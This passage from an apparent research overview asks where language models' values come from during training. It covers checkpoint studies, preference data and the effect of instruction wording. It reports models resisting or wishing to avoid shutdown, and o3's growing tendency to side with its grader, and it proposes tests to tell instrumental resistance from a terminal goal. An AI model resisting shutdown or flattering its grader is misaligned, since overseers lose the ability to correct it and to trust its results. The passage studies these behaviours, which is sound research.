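Researchers can also find out when a tendency changes by measuring it in checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* does this for Olmo 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The test has 43,960 requests, each of which creates a conflict between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, from a set of 265. The model's ranking of these values changed most when it learned from example conversations and from pairs of better and worse answers, and least during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

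This suggests that most of the everyday values in Olmo's answers came from examples and comparisons. But a reward for correct mathematics is unlikely to make a model more or less playful, so the result is weak evidence about values that do affect the score. The tendency to side with the grader, for instance, grew during o3's reinforcement learning.

The data used in each training stage matters at least as much as the method. *Value Drifts* (2025) also found that training on example conversations largely sets a model's values, while training on pairs of answers changed them little. The preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express similar values, so the model had little to learn from the difference. When the answers in each pair differed more in their values, the same method did change the model's values.

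Some tendencies appear later in training than people expect. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven pretrained models with their finished versions and traces geopolitical bias to the later training rather than the pretraining text. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an early questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more training on human ratings. That training combines human judgement with optimisation, so either could have caused the increase.

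Checkpoints show when a tendency appears, but later training may only bring out a character the model learned in pretraining. Researchers could get closer to a cause by training two copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, rewarding one for success and the other at random. If only the first began to resist shutdown, rewarding success would be the likely cause, at least in a model already trained on human text.

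### When a value stops paying

The last approach removes the advantage the value gave the agent. A model that resists shutdown only so that its task gets finished has no reason to resist once another system can finish it. If the resistance is a habit built by reward, it should last longer and fade only as new training stops rewarding it. A model that values its own survival might keep resisting even at some cost to its task.

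Giving models clearer instructions is a simple version of this test. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that clearer wording ended the resistance to shutdown they had seen. They concluded that the behaviour depended too heavily on wording to be much evidence of a terminal goal. They didn't claim that the same instructions would work everywhere, and some models may have detected that the threat wasn't real.

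Testing whether a value persists after it stops being useful is better for separating terminal from instrumental values than for finding where a value came from. The language models in the game experiments had copied their cooperative leaning, but they quickly lost it once reward favoured greed. The maze agent had learned to chase keys through reward, and it kept chasing them after they became useless.
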